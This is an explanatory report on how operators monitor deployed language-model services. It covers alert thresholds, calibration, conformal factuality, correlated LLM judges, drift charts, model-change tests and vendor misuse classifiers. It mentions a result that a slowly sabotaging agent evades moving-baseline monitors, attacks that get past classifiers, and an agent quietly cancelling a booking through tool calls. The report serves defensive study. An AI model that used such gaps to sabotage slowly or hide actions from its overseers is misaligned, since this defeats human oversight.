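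| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 70 |
| 0.5% | 800 | 495 | 62% | 309 |

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alert can read 210 in a seven-hour day, so the first detector would need about 27 reviewers and the second about six. Raising the first detector's threshold wouldn't make it match the second, because a higher threshold would also miss some of the 800 true alerts.

Costs matter too. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, an alert is worth raising when the probability *p* that the answer is faulty satisfies

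$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss costs $100 and a false alarm costs $2, the company should flag any output with more than about a 2% chance of being faulty. Even the first detector is worth using at those costs, since it prevents $80,000 of damage a day for $9,900 spent reviewing false alarms. It stops paying for itself when a miss costs less than about six times as much as a false alarm (4,950 false alarms divided by 800 faults caught). But if the company has only three reviewers, they can read only 630 alerts a day, and that limit sets the threshold regardless of the costs.

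### Calibration on held-out traffic

Held-out traffic consists of past answers that people have labelled but nobody has used to build or tune the detector. To aim for a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the company can sort 1,000 acceptable held-out answers by score and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score.

This threshold is imprecise because it depends on only a few answers. The true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.0%, or about 160 to 1,000 false alarms a day. With 10,000 acceptable answers and the threshold at the fiftieth-highest score, the range narrows to about 370 to 640 a day.

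The cost rule needs a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed fault rates, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are faulty. Calibration depends on how common faults are. Suppose a vendor calibrated its detector on a benchmark where half the answers were faulty. A score of 0.8 then means the odds that an answer is faulty are 4 to 1. In the company's traffic, where 1% of answers are faulty, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

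### Conformal factuality

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to false claims. Their method removes doubtful claims from an answer before the user sees it:

1. Collect calibration questions, let the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
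2. Give every claim a score for how likely it is to be true, and have people mark which claims really are true.
3. For each answer, note the highest score that any false claim received. A filter has to remove everything up to that score to make the answer fully correct.
4. Sort those numbers. With *n* answers and a tolerated error rate α, take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above it.

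Suppose the leave company has nine calibration answers, and the highest score of a false claim in each is 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. It wants at least 80% of its answers to contain no false claim, so α is 0.2 and the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. A new answer contains three claims: staff can carry over five days (0.88), they must take them by 31 March (0.97) and a manager must approve (0.40). The filter removes the claim about the manager because its score is below the threshold.

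The guarantee follows from a simple ranking argument. The new answer also has a highest false-claim score, although nobody knows it. If the new answer is like the other nine, its number is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, so it is no higher than the eighth of the nine known numbers with probability 8/10. In general,

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the filter then has to remove more claims. It is an average over all questions, so the assistant could be right 95% of the time about carrying over leave and far less often about parental leave. An answer counts as correct even if the filter has removed all its claims.

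Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. They scored each claim much as SelfCheckGPT does, using five extra answers. On biographies, the filter removed around half of the claims, and the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%. On real Google queries, it removed about a quarter of the claims, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and three award nominations but kept the account of his career.

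The results matched the targets on average over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation across splits was about nine points, partly because each half contained only 25 answers.

The same ranking argument can limit false alarms if the company ranks the scores of acceptable answers instead of those of false claims. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%, the company needs at least 199 acceptable answers.

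### When live traffic stops resembling the calibration data

Everything above assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and future ones could be shuffled together without anyone being able to tell which came first. Live services often break this assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, measured the effect in systems that answer from a reference text. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on answers from a small open model, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict or the task was mathematics.

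They also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of falsehoods to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but far more answers came out empty. Every question in these experiments came with a reference text sufficient to answer it, so a live system with an imperfect search could do worse.

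The guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the live data, according to a theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on a different use of the method. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If 5% of the assistant's questions are suddenly about a new law and the rest are as before, the distance is at most 0.05, and a 90% guarantee becomes 85%. The company can make this correction only if it notices the new questions.

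### A cheap detector first, or one joint score

The company can save money by running a cheap detector on every answer and an expensive LLM judge only on what the cheap one flags. Suppose the cheap detector catches 95% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. The judge then checks only 10,850 of the 100,000 answers, of which 950 are faulty and 9,900 are acceptable. If it flags 85% of the faulty answers and 5% of the acceptable ones, reviewers get about 808 true alerts and 495 false ones, almost the same as with the better detector in the first table.

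The judge can't recover the 50 faults that the first detector missed. Its 5% false-alarm rate is also too low if the company measured it on ordinary answers, because the two detectors often wrongly flag the same acceptable answers. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of the acceptable answers that the first detector flagged, the false alarms rise to 1,980.

A small NLI model would make a good first stage. Chen and colleagues found that such models matched or beat language models asked to score each claim, and reported that they used over a hundred times less computation. Their table implies a factor of about 29 per run for the open model gpt-oss-20b. The language-model scorers usually averaged five runs, which may explain the difference.

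A joint score combines the anomaly score, the support score and the missing-citation signal. To build it, the company runs every detector on a set of labelled answers and fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that weights each signal by how much it adds to the others. This can catch an answer that looks slightly wrong in several ways, which a two-stage system would stop checking after the first stage. But it needs labelled faults, and every detector has to run on every answer.

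### Why several alarms may count as one

Multiplying the evidence from several flags, instead of measuring their combined performance on labelled faults, is valid only if the detectors err independently. A flag from a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.80/0.05 = 16. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, one flag gives a probability of 14%. If the detectors err independently, two flags would give 72%, and three would give 98%.

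Those last two figures are right only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. If the second and third are copies of the first, the probability after three flags is still 14%. Real detectors fall between these two cases. Suppose that, among the answers the first detector flags, the second also flags 95% of the faulty ones and 60% of the acceptable ones. A second flag then multiplies the odds that an answer is faulty by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability from 14% to 20%.

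LLM judges are further from independent than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one text supports another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The mean correlation between the errors of two judges, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

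$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with that correlation could not bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On two other collections, the best judge alone beat the panel.

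The collections contain many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be fair readings. Kohli accounted for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed, but the disagreement explained only a small part of the gap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, which were together equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

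A company that wants a second check would therefore probably gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as the retrieval log, than from another judge. Either way, it should use its own labelled answers to measure how often its detectors are wrong about the same answer.

### Looking for misses among the answers nobody flagged

Reviewing alerts reveals false alarms but not the faulty answers the detector missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone has to read a random sample of the answers it passed.

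Suppose the reviewers read 300 unflagged answers and find no fault. If a fraction *p* of all unflagged answers were faulty, the chance of that would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a sample of 300 unflagged answers contains no faults, the true fault rate among unflagged answers may still be about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The detector with the 0.5% false alarm rate leaves 98,705 answers unflagged each day, and 1% of those is about 987 faults, more than the 800 it catches. It may therefore be catching only about 45% of faults.

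Finding no faults in a sample of 300 unflagged answers would also be unsurprising. If the detector really catches 80% of the faults, it misses 200 a day, or about one in 490 unflagged answers, so more than half of such samples would contain none.

Reviewers who read 300 answers a day will read 1,500 in a five-day week. If three are faulty, the estimated rate is 0.2% and the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 58% to 95%. Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the answers that scored just below the threshold, provided they weight each result by how likely the answer was to be picked. Reviewers also miss some faults. If they notice only four in five, a measured fault rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.25%.

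### A fault that spreads across all traffic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error introduced on 5 August sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited how engineers could look at users' conversations. Anthropic plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

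One slightly worse answer proves little, but thousands of answers can show a shift. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when it leaves the range

$$\mu \pm k\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from a normal period and *k* is often 3. On a normal day the better detector raises 1,295 alerts. If σ is 36, about what chance alone would produce, the limits are 1,187 and 1,403. Real traffic also varies with holidays and days of the week, so the company should measure σ from its own records.

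A lasting rise of 80 alerts a day would stay inside those limits on most days. A CUSUM chart detects it by accumulating small excesses. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which uses such a chart to check whether a model's probabilities are still accurate, gives the usual formula:

$$U_i = \max(0,\; U_{i-1} + X_i - \mu_0 - K)$$

Here *X* is today's number of alerts, μ₀ is the normal mean and *K* is an allowance for noise. If *K* is 18 and the alarm threshold is 180, the extra 80 alerts a day add an average of 62 a day to the running total, so the alarm goes off around the third day.

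*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes setting an alert limit as a trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection. A three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once in every 370 checks, so a team that checks 20 numbers every hour will average more than one a day.

### Testing whether the model has changed

Two-sample tests check whether two collections of outputs could have come from the same source. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names the standard ones in monitoring software: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measures such as answer length, and the Population Stability Index for categories such as topic. With 100,000 answers a day, even a difference of one percentage point will be statistically significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so a team should also decide how large a shift must be to matter.

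If users start asking different questions, the answers will change although the model hasn't. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid this by sending the same set of prompts to a service and to a trusted reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date. Their statistic compares completions *y* from the reference *P* and the service *Q*:

$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y_P, y_P')] + E[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,E[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

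The function *k* counts the positions where two completions of a prompt have the same token. If the model is unchanged, completions match across the two groups as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. The test shuffles the completions between the groups many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large it could be by chance.

The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Chance alone would flag one or two of the 31 at the 5% significance level used in their simulations. Each test cost less than a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses the same test on resellers of well-known models and warns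 that passing doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and compare the average log-probabilities of the candidate tokens over time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with this method cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality tests, and the method was better at finding small changes. It found 37 suspected changes at 189 services in just over four months, although none of the four providers they contacted confirmed one. Only 23% of the services on the gateway OpenRouter returned the log-probabilities the method needs.

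*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Three samples from a tied prompt can agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the method uses five prompts. In a live trial that counted only changes lasting at least four days, eight of 53 services changed within 23 days. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which a 14-billion-parameter model replaced a 7-billion-parameter one.

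These tests detect change, whether or not it is harmful. Chauvin and colleagues suggest treating a positive result as a reason to run the more expensive checks. The tests can also miss a fault that affects few requests. In a test of 250 completions, Anthropic's routing error would have affected about two at first and 40 at its peak.

### Rebuilding the baseline

The company should rebuild its baseline and recalibrate its thresholds after it deliberately changes something, such as the model, the standing instruction or the leave policy. It should also do so when reviewers have investigated a shift and found it harmless, for example a group of new customers who write in Polish. It should not do so because of a run of unexplained alerts.

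Many systems instead update the baseline automatically from recent traffic. Suppose a slowly spreading fault raises the daily alert count by two each day, and the control chart takes its mean from the previous 30 days. Each day's count is then about 31 above the mean. The limit is 108 above the mean, so the chart raises no alarm, even though reviewers are getting 360 more alerts a day after half a year. A chart with a fixed mean would have raised the alarm after about 54 days.

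*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested alert limits in a simulation of five AI agents that exchange information and learn from each other. Fixed limits raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly didn't. The researchers then made one agent replace its answers with a useless phrase. The moving limits caught the change when it happened within 10 steps, but when it was spread over 800 steps, the limits moved along with it and the other agents' accuracy declined permanently. Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow saboteur can evade any moving baseline like this one, and they conjecture that every monitor will either raise false alarms as agents learn or miss slow sabotage.

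An anomaly score can also miss a fault if the baseline contains examples of it. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the baseline almost stopped Feng and colleagues' detector from flagging Swahili. Twenty unnoticed faulty answers of one kind could presumably hide that fault in the same way, and with a nearest-neighbour score, one is enough.

The company can reduce the risk by adding only answers that a reviewer has read, which the random samples of unflagged answers already provide. It can also keep a collection of known faults and check after each rebuild that the detectors still flag them. It can keep the original baseline for comparison as well. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) measures change against both the previous period and the starting point. A slow fault may never show up when each period is compared with the one before,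 but the difference from the starting point keeps growing.

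## How well do these detectors perform in production?

Control charts can show that a detector's behavior is stable, but not that it detects faults well. The easiest evidence of performance to find is a vendor test, which the detector's maker runs on data prepared in advance, usually a public benchmark. An operator measurement is better because it uses a service's own live traffic, which contains real questions and has faults at their real frequency. However, the operator still decides what to count and what to publish. An independent measurement, made on live traffic by someone with no stake in the result, would be best.

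### Datadog's hallucination judge

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other companies' systems, uses an LLM judge to detect hallucinations in RAG services. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier explain how they built the detector and why they ruled out three other methods. Many customers rent their models, so the detector can't read the hidden states. Regenerating each answer several times is often five to ten times as expensive. In their view, small trained checkers begin to fail when the documents are long and the reasoning has several layers.

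The judge receives the question, the passages and the answer, and fills in a form listing every point on which the answer and the passages disagree. For each point, it must quote both texts and choose "contradiction" or "unsupported claim". It can also mark the point as an agreement, in case an objection it has started writing turns out to be unfounded. A simple program then makes the decision from the completed form. For the leave assistant's answer, the form would list "up to five days" against "ten days" as a contradiction and the manager's approval as unsupported. Customers can choose to receive alerts for contradictions only.

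Forcing a model to write in a strict format can make it reason worse, so the judge works in two steps. It first writes its analysis in free text, with instructions to criticise its own reasoning and consider other interpretations. A smaller model then puts the result into the required format, while software blocks any token that would break it. The prompt labels the passages "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer", so that the judge treats the passages as the authority.

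Biswas and Vernier ran the judge on GPT-4o and compared it with Lynx, an open detector with 8 billion parameters from Patronus AI, and with GPT-4o using Patronus AI's prompt. They used 14,900 answers from HaluBench, where a language model made the faulty answers by altering correct ones, and the 2,700 test responses from RAGTruth.

| Detector | HaluBench precision | HaluBench detection rate | HaluBench F1 | RAGTruth precision | RAGTruth detection rate | RAGTruth F1 |
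|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's judge, GPT-4o | 86.9% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| Lynx (8B) | 83.1% | 84.1% | 83.6% | 63.7% | 86.1% | 73.3% |
| Patronus AI's prompt, GPT-4o | 88.5% | 84.1% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 68.1% | 77.7% |

Datadog's judge has a lower F1 than the Patronus AI prompt on HaluBench but a higher one on RAGTruth, which has more natural errors. F1 doesn't show how many faults each detector catches or how many false alarms a reviewer would have to check. For every 100 faulty responses in RAGTruth, Datadog's judge caught 83 and raised 22 false alarms, while the Patronus AI prompt caught 68 and raised seven. Catching 15 more faults may justify three times as many false alarms when around 40% of the responses are faulty. In a service where 1% are faulty, the same detection and false alarm rates would mean that roughly 5% to 7% of the responses flagged by Datadog's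 judge were faulty, compared with 11% to 16% for the Patronus AI prompt. (The ranges allow for between a third and 43% of the test responses being faulty.) The company with the leave assistant could reasonably prefer the Patronus AI prompt despite its lower F1 on RAGTruth.

This is a vendor test, and none of the scores comes from customer traffic. Live use also adds a source of error. Datadog asks customers to annotate their logs so that the judge can find the question and the context, and if an annotation leaves out a retrieved passage, every claim from that passage will look unsupported.

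Datadog also offers scores from Ragas, an open-source set of LLM judges. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* recommends running the judges on a sample of the traffic, because their calls go through the customer's own account with its model provider. A 10% sample is enough to estimate how often the assistant is wrong, but it will miss at least nine in ten of the wrong answers.

### Grounding checks from Amazon and Microsoft

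A company that rents its model through a cloud provider may be able to turn on a grounding check in the settings. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes Amazon's version, which gives each response one score for whether the source supports it and another for whether it answers the question. The customer sets a minimum for each score, and the check blocks responses that fall below either.

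Amazon's detector has two tiers, which can score the same response differently. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so it might well block the correct answer that a part-time employee can carry over three days. The Standard tier tolerates reasoning and small talk, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for uses that involve them. If the company later updates its settings without naming the tier, AWS resets it to Classic, and the old threshold is then applied to Classic scores. The daily alert count would probably jump even though the assistant's answers had not got worse.

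Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a check with a fast mode that only reports whether the text is grounded and a slower one that explains which parts are not. The page refers readers elsewhere for the current length limits. Those below come from its 2024 version and may have changed.

| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Longest source | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters (2024) |
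| Longest question | 1,000 characters | 7,500 characters (2024) |
| Longest response | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters (2024) |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish in Classic; those of Amazon's other Standard filters in Standard | English; accepts others without the same accuracy |
| Output | Two scores | A verdict, with optional explanation or correction |

The reservist who asked about military leave in Polish would be outside the supported languages of Amazon's Classic tier and of Microsoft's check.

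The price is low. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists €0.17 per 1,000 text units in its European cloud, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters. If the passages, question and answer together come to ten units, checking 100,000 answers a day costs about €172, less than the wages of a few reviewers. Neither AWS nor Microsoft gives the delay in seconds in its description of its check, though Microsoft's *Quickstart* warned in 2024 that the explaining mode takes longer. At that time, the mode also required the customer's own GPT-4 Turbo. In December 2025, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* still listed the whole check as a preview.

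Microsoft's optional correction feature, also a preview, rewrites unsupported text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction drops the date, so a user who reads the answer a year later sees an old rate presented as current. Correction could do more harm in the leave assistant. If the assistant correctly answered "five days" but the search had fetched last year's policy, which allowed ten, the correction would replace a true answer with a false one and, unless the company also logged the original, leave no alert for a reviewer to read.

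Neither description includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate. AWS claims that a separate feature, Automated Reasoning checks, identifies correct responses with "up to 99% accuracy". This is the vendor's own best-case figure, and accuracy means little when faults are rare.

### Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic

Better measurements exist for misuse detectors, which look for users trying to get dangerous help from a model. They would not flag hallucinations, such as a false statement about leave. The measurements are still useful for judging cost, false alarms and performance on unfamiliar inputs, because operators run these detectors on very large services.

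*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response alone. But some harmful responses look harmless without the prompt, so the new system classifies the response together with its prompt.

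Anthropic paid people to try to defeat each version. The old version had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the first version that read the prompt and response together had two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but with so few failures, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the new version's favour about one time in four. The new version also used a larger model to check responses. For both reasons, the comparison is only weak evidence for scoring the prompt and response together.

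Running the larger model on everything raised the cost by half, so the final system starts with a linear probe on Claude's own hidden states. The probe is almost free. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a comparable probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

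$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier ranked attempted attacks less similarly than two classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. This fits the finding that a second check helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence.

Anthropic tested the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a new system typically runs alongside the existing one without affecting what users see. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%.

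| System | Compute relative to the old system | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. The improvement is smaller in their own table, where the old design refused only 0.073% and the final system refused more than the two versions before it. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. It may also be harder to defeat, but its failure rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028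 per 1,000, which is above the old system's rate.

The operator measured the 0.05% flag rate, which includes both correct and incorrect flags. The false alarm rate can therefore hardly exceed one in 2,000, which is excellent. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmless, so the precision is unknown, as is the detection rate on live traffic. The failure rates come from paid attackers and should be grouped with the vendor tests.

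The table also offers a rare comparison of a public dataset with live traffic. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On live traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The refusal rate expected from the public data was therefore too high by a factor of up to 2.6, which was a harmless error in this case.

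At the final system's rates, a service with 100,000 responses a day would have 5,500 second checks and 50 alerts, which one reviewer could read in a morning. A hallucination detector for the leave company is unlikely to do as well, because a false answer about leave looks almost exactly like a true one, while hardly any ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a nerve agent.

False alarms can also be rare on average but frequent enough for some users, such as working chemists, to make a service nearly unusable. In the original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the false alarm rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, which are much more advanced. Larger classifiers generally did better, which suggests the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish hard questions from dangerous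 ones.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how well probes work when prompts in live use are much longer than those in the training data. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and read only the prompt, not the response. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

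The team trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. For the long tests, they surrounded ordinary coding requests with code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and did much the same with harmful requests.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
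|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Probe that averages over ten tokens at a time | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The two probes in the middle rows look reasonable on short prompts but are useless on long ones. Averaging dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest scores leads to false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. The probe in the last row, which the team selected for further experiments, computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest. A stray token can't trigger it alone, and a short attack still fills a whole window,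 so the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute it.

Grounding checks involve the same choice, so the leave company should test any detector on its longest documents and answers, even if most are short.

As with the chemists, people with a legitimate interest in the subject get more of the false alarms. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the two security groups, flagging 14.1% and 19.7% respectively. Google deliberately accepted more false alarms on security questions, giving each one 1/25 the weight of a false alarm on ordinary traffic when it chose thresholds. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. One alternative missed only 5% of them but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations.

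The team then used the probe's result for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so more data could change the ranking of the methods.

Some of the test prompts came from real users, with personal details removed, so they are more realistic than most benchmarks. But the developers assembled and labelled the collections beforehand, and some of the prompts are synthetic. The figures in the table therefore belong with the vendor tests, even though Google also operates the service.

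### Stopping an answer while it appears

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. Suppose the leave assistant writes 200 tokens at 50 tokens a second. The user starts reading within a fraction of a second, but the answer takes four seconds to finish. A detector that needs the whole answer can flag an error only after the chatbot has shown it to the user.

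Amazon's relevance check has this problem by design. It treats the whole response as relevant if any part of it is, so it can't mark a response irrelevant until the last part has arrived. AWS acknowledges that a user may receive an entire irrelevant response before the check marks it. Bifrost, a gateway that can apply Amazon's checks, holds the response back until it is complete and then checks it. A user of the leave assistant would see an empty screen for four seconds plus the time the check takes.

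Anthropic's probe runs while Claude writes, and a flag blocks everything that follows. This requires a special kind of training, because the labels describe whole conversations, not positions in them. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving position *t* in the text the weight

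$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where *z̄* is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If a harmful conversation has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate, since it would cut off the rest of the answer.

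A grounding check is harder to run this way because it needs a complete claim, and a fragment such as "You can carry over" can't yet be compared with section 4. The leave company could check each sentence before releasing it, so the user would wait only for the first sentence to be generated and checked. But if the third sentence contains an exception that corrects the first, checking the first sentence alone would raise a false alarm.

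### What logs and complaints leave out

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, has the most detailed list of such practical difficulties. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with AI developers, companies that use their models, researchers and federal agencies. They recorded the difficulties people reported but didn't measure how common or serious each one was. Their review stops at June 2025, before the Anthropic and Google studies.

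Privacy is a recurring problem because activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent. Even timestamps can help an outsider identify a user. The usual solution is to remove personal details, but this can make a log useless for checking hallucinations. If the software deletes names, dates and amounts from a conversation about leave, a reviewer can no longer tell whether the assistant got the date right. The choice of detector can also raise privacy issues. Amazon's Standard tier requires the customer to let AWS route requests to other regions, so a company with personnel data first has to find out which regions those are.

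Many companies also rely on users to report mistakes. One workshop participant expected automated surveys to get no answer, or to get answers only "by people who are unhappy". In the leave example, such reports would give a misleading picture of the errors. Suppose the assistant tells 100 employees they have too few days and 100 others they have too many. Perhaps 20 of the first group complain at once, and two of the second group complain months later, when payroll rejects their request. From these complaints, the company would conclude that 10 in 11 errors understate leave, when only half do. Citations may make this worse. Biswas warns that invented answers with sources give users false confidence, and a confident user has no reason to complain.

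Some harmful actions never appear in a system's text output. Suppose the leave assistant can also book leave in the payroll software. An employee asks for Friday off, and it replies, "Done, you have Friday off." The reply is true and ordinary, but the record of its tool calls shows that it also cancelled her August holiday to free up a day. No check on the reply would find this, just as a check on the agent's final answer could have missed the Medicare access. Someone has to monitor the tool records, which Rao and colleagues report are often scattered across several systems. The identifiers that would link an action to a particular agent aren't standardised yet. When employees put work questions to a chatbot through their personal accounts, the company has no record of the exchange.

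### Who has checked the checkers?

One participant in the NIST workshops asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" Rao and colleagues list the question under a lack of trusted standards. They found no agreement on what to measure, how to set a baseline or what deviation should trigger a response. Correct labels for live answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also said that vendors have no reason to build monitoring until customers want it, and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

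None of the performance figures from Datadog, Amazon, Anthropic or Google were measured independently. Outsiders have measured live services for other purposes. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, monitored them for unannounced model changes, which requires only the ability to send prompts. Measuring how many faulty outputs a detector misses requires access to other people's conversations. The AuthenHallu study came close to such a measurement by using authentic conversations, but these came from old public records, and the study tested general-purpose models as detectors rather than products in live use.

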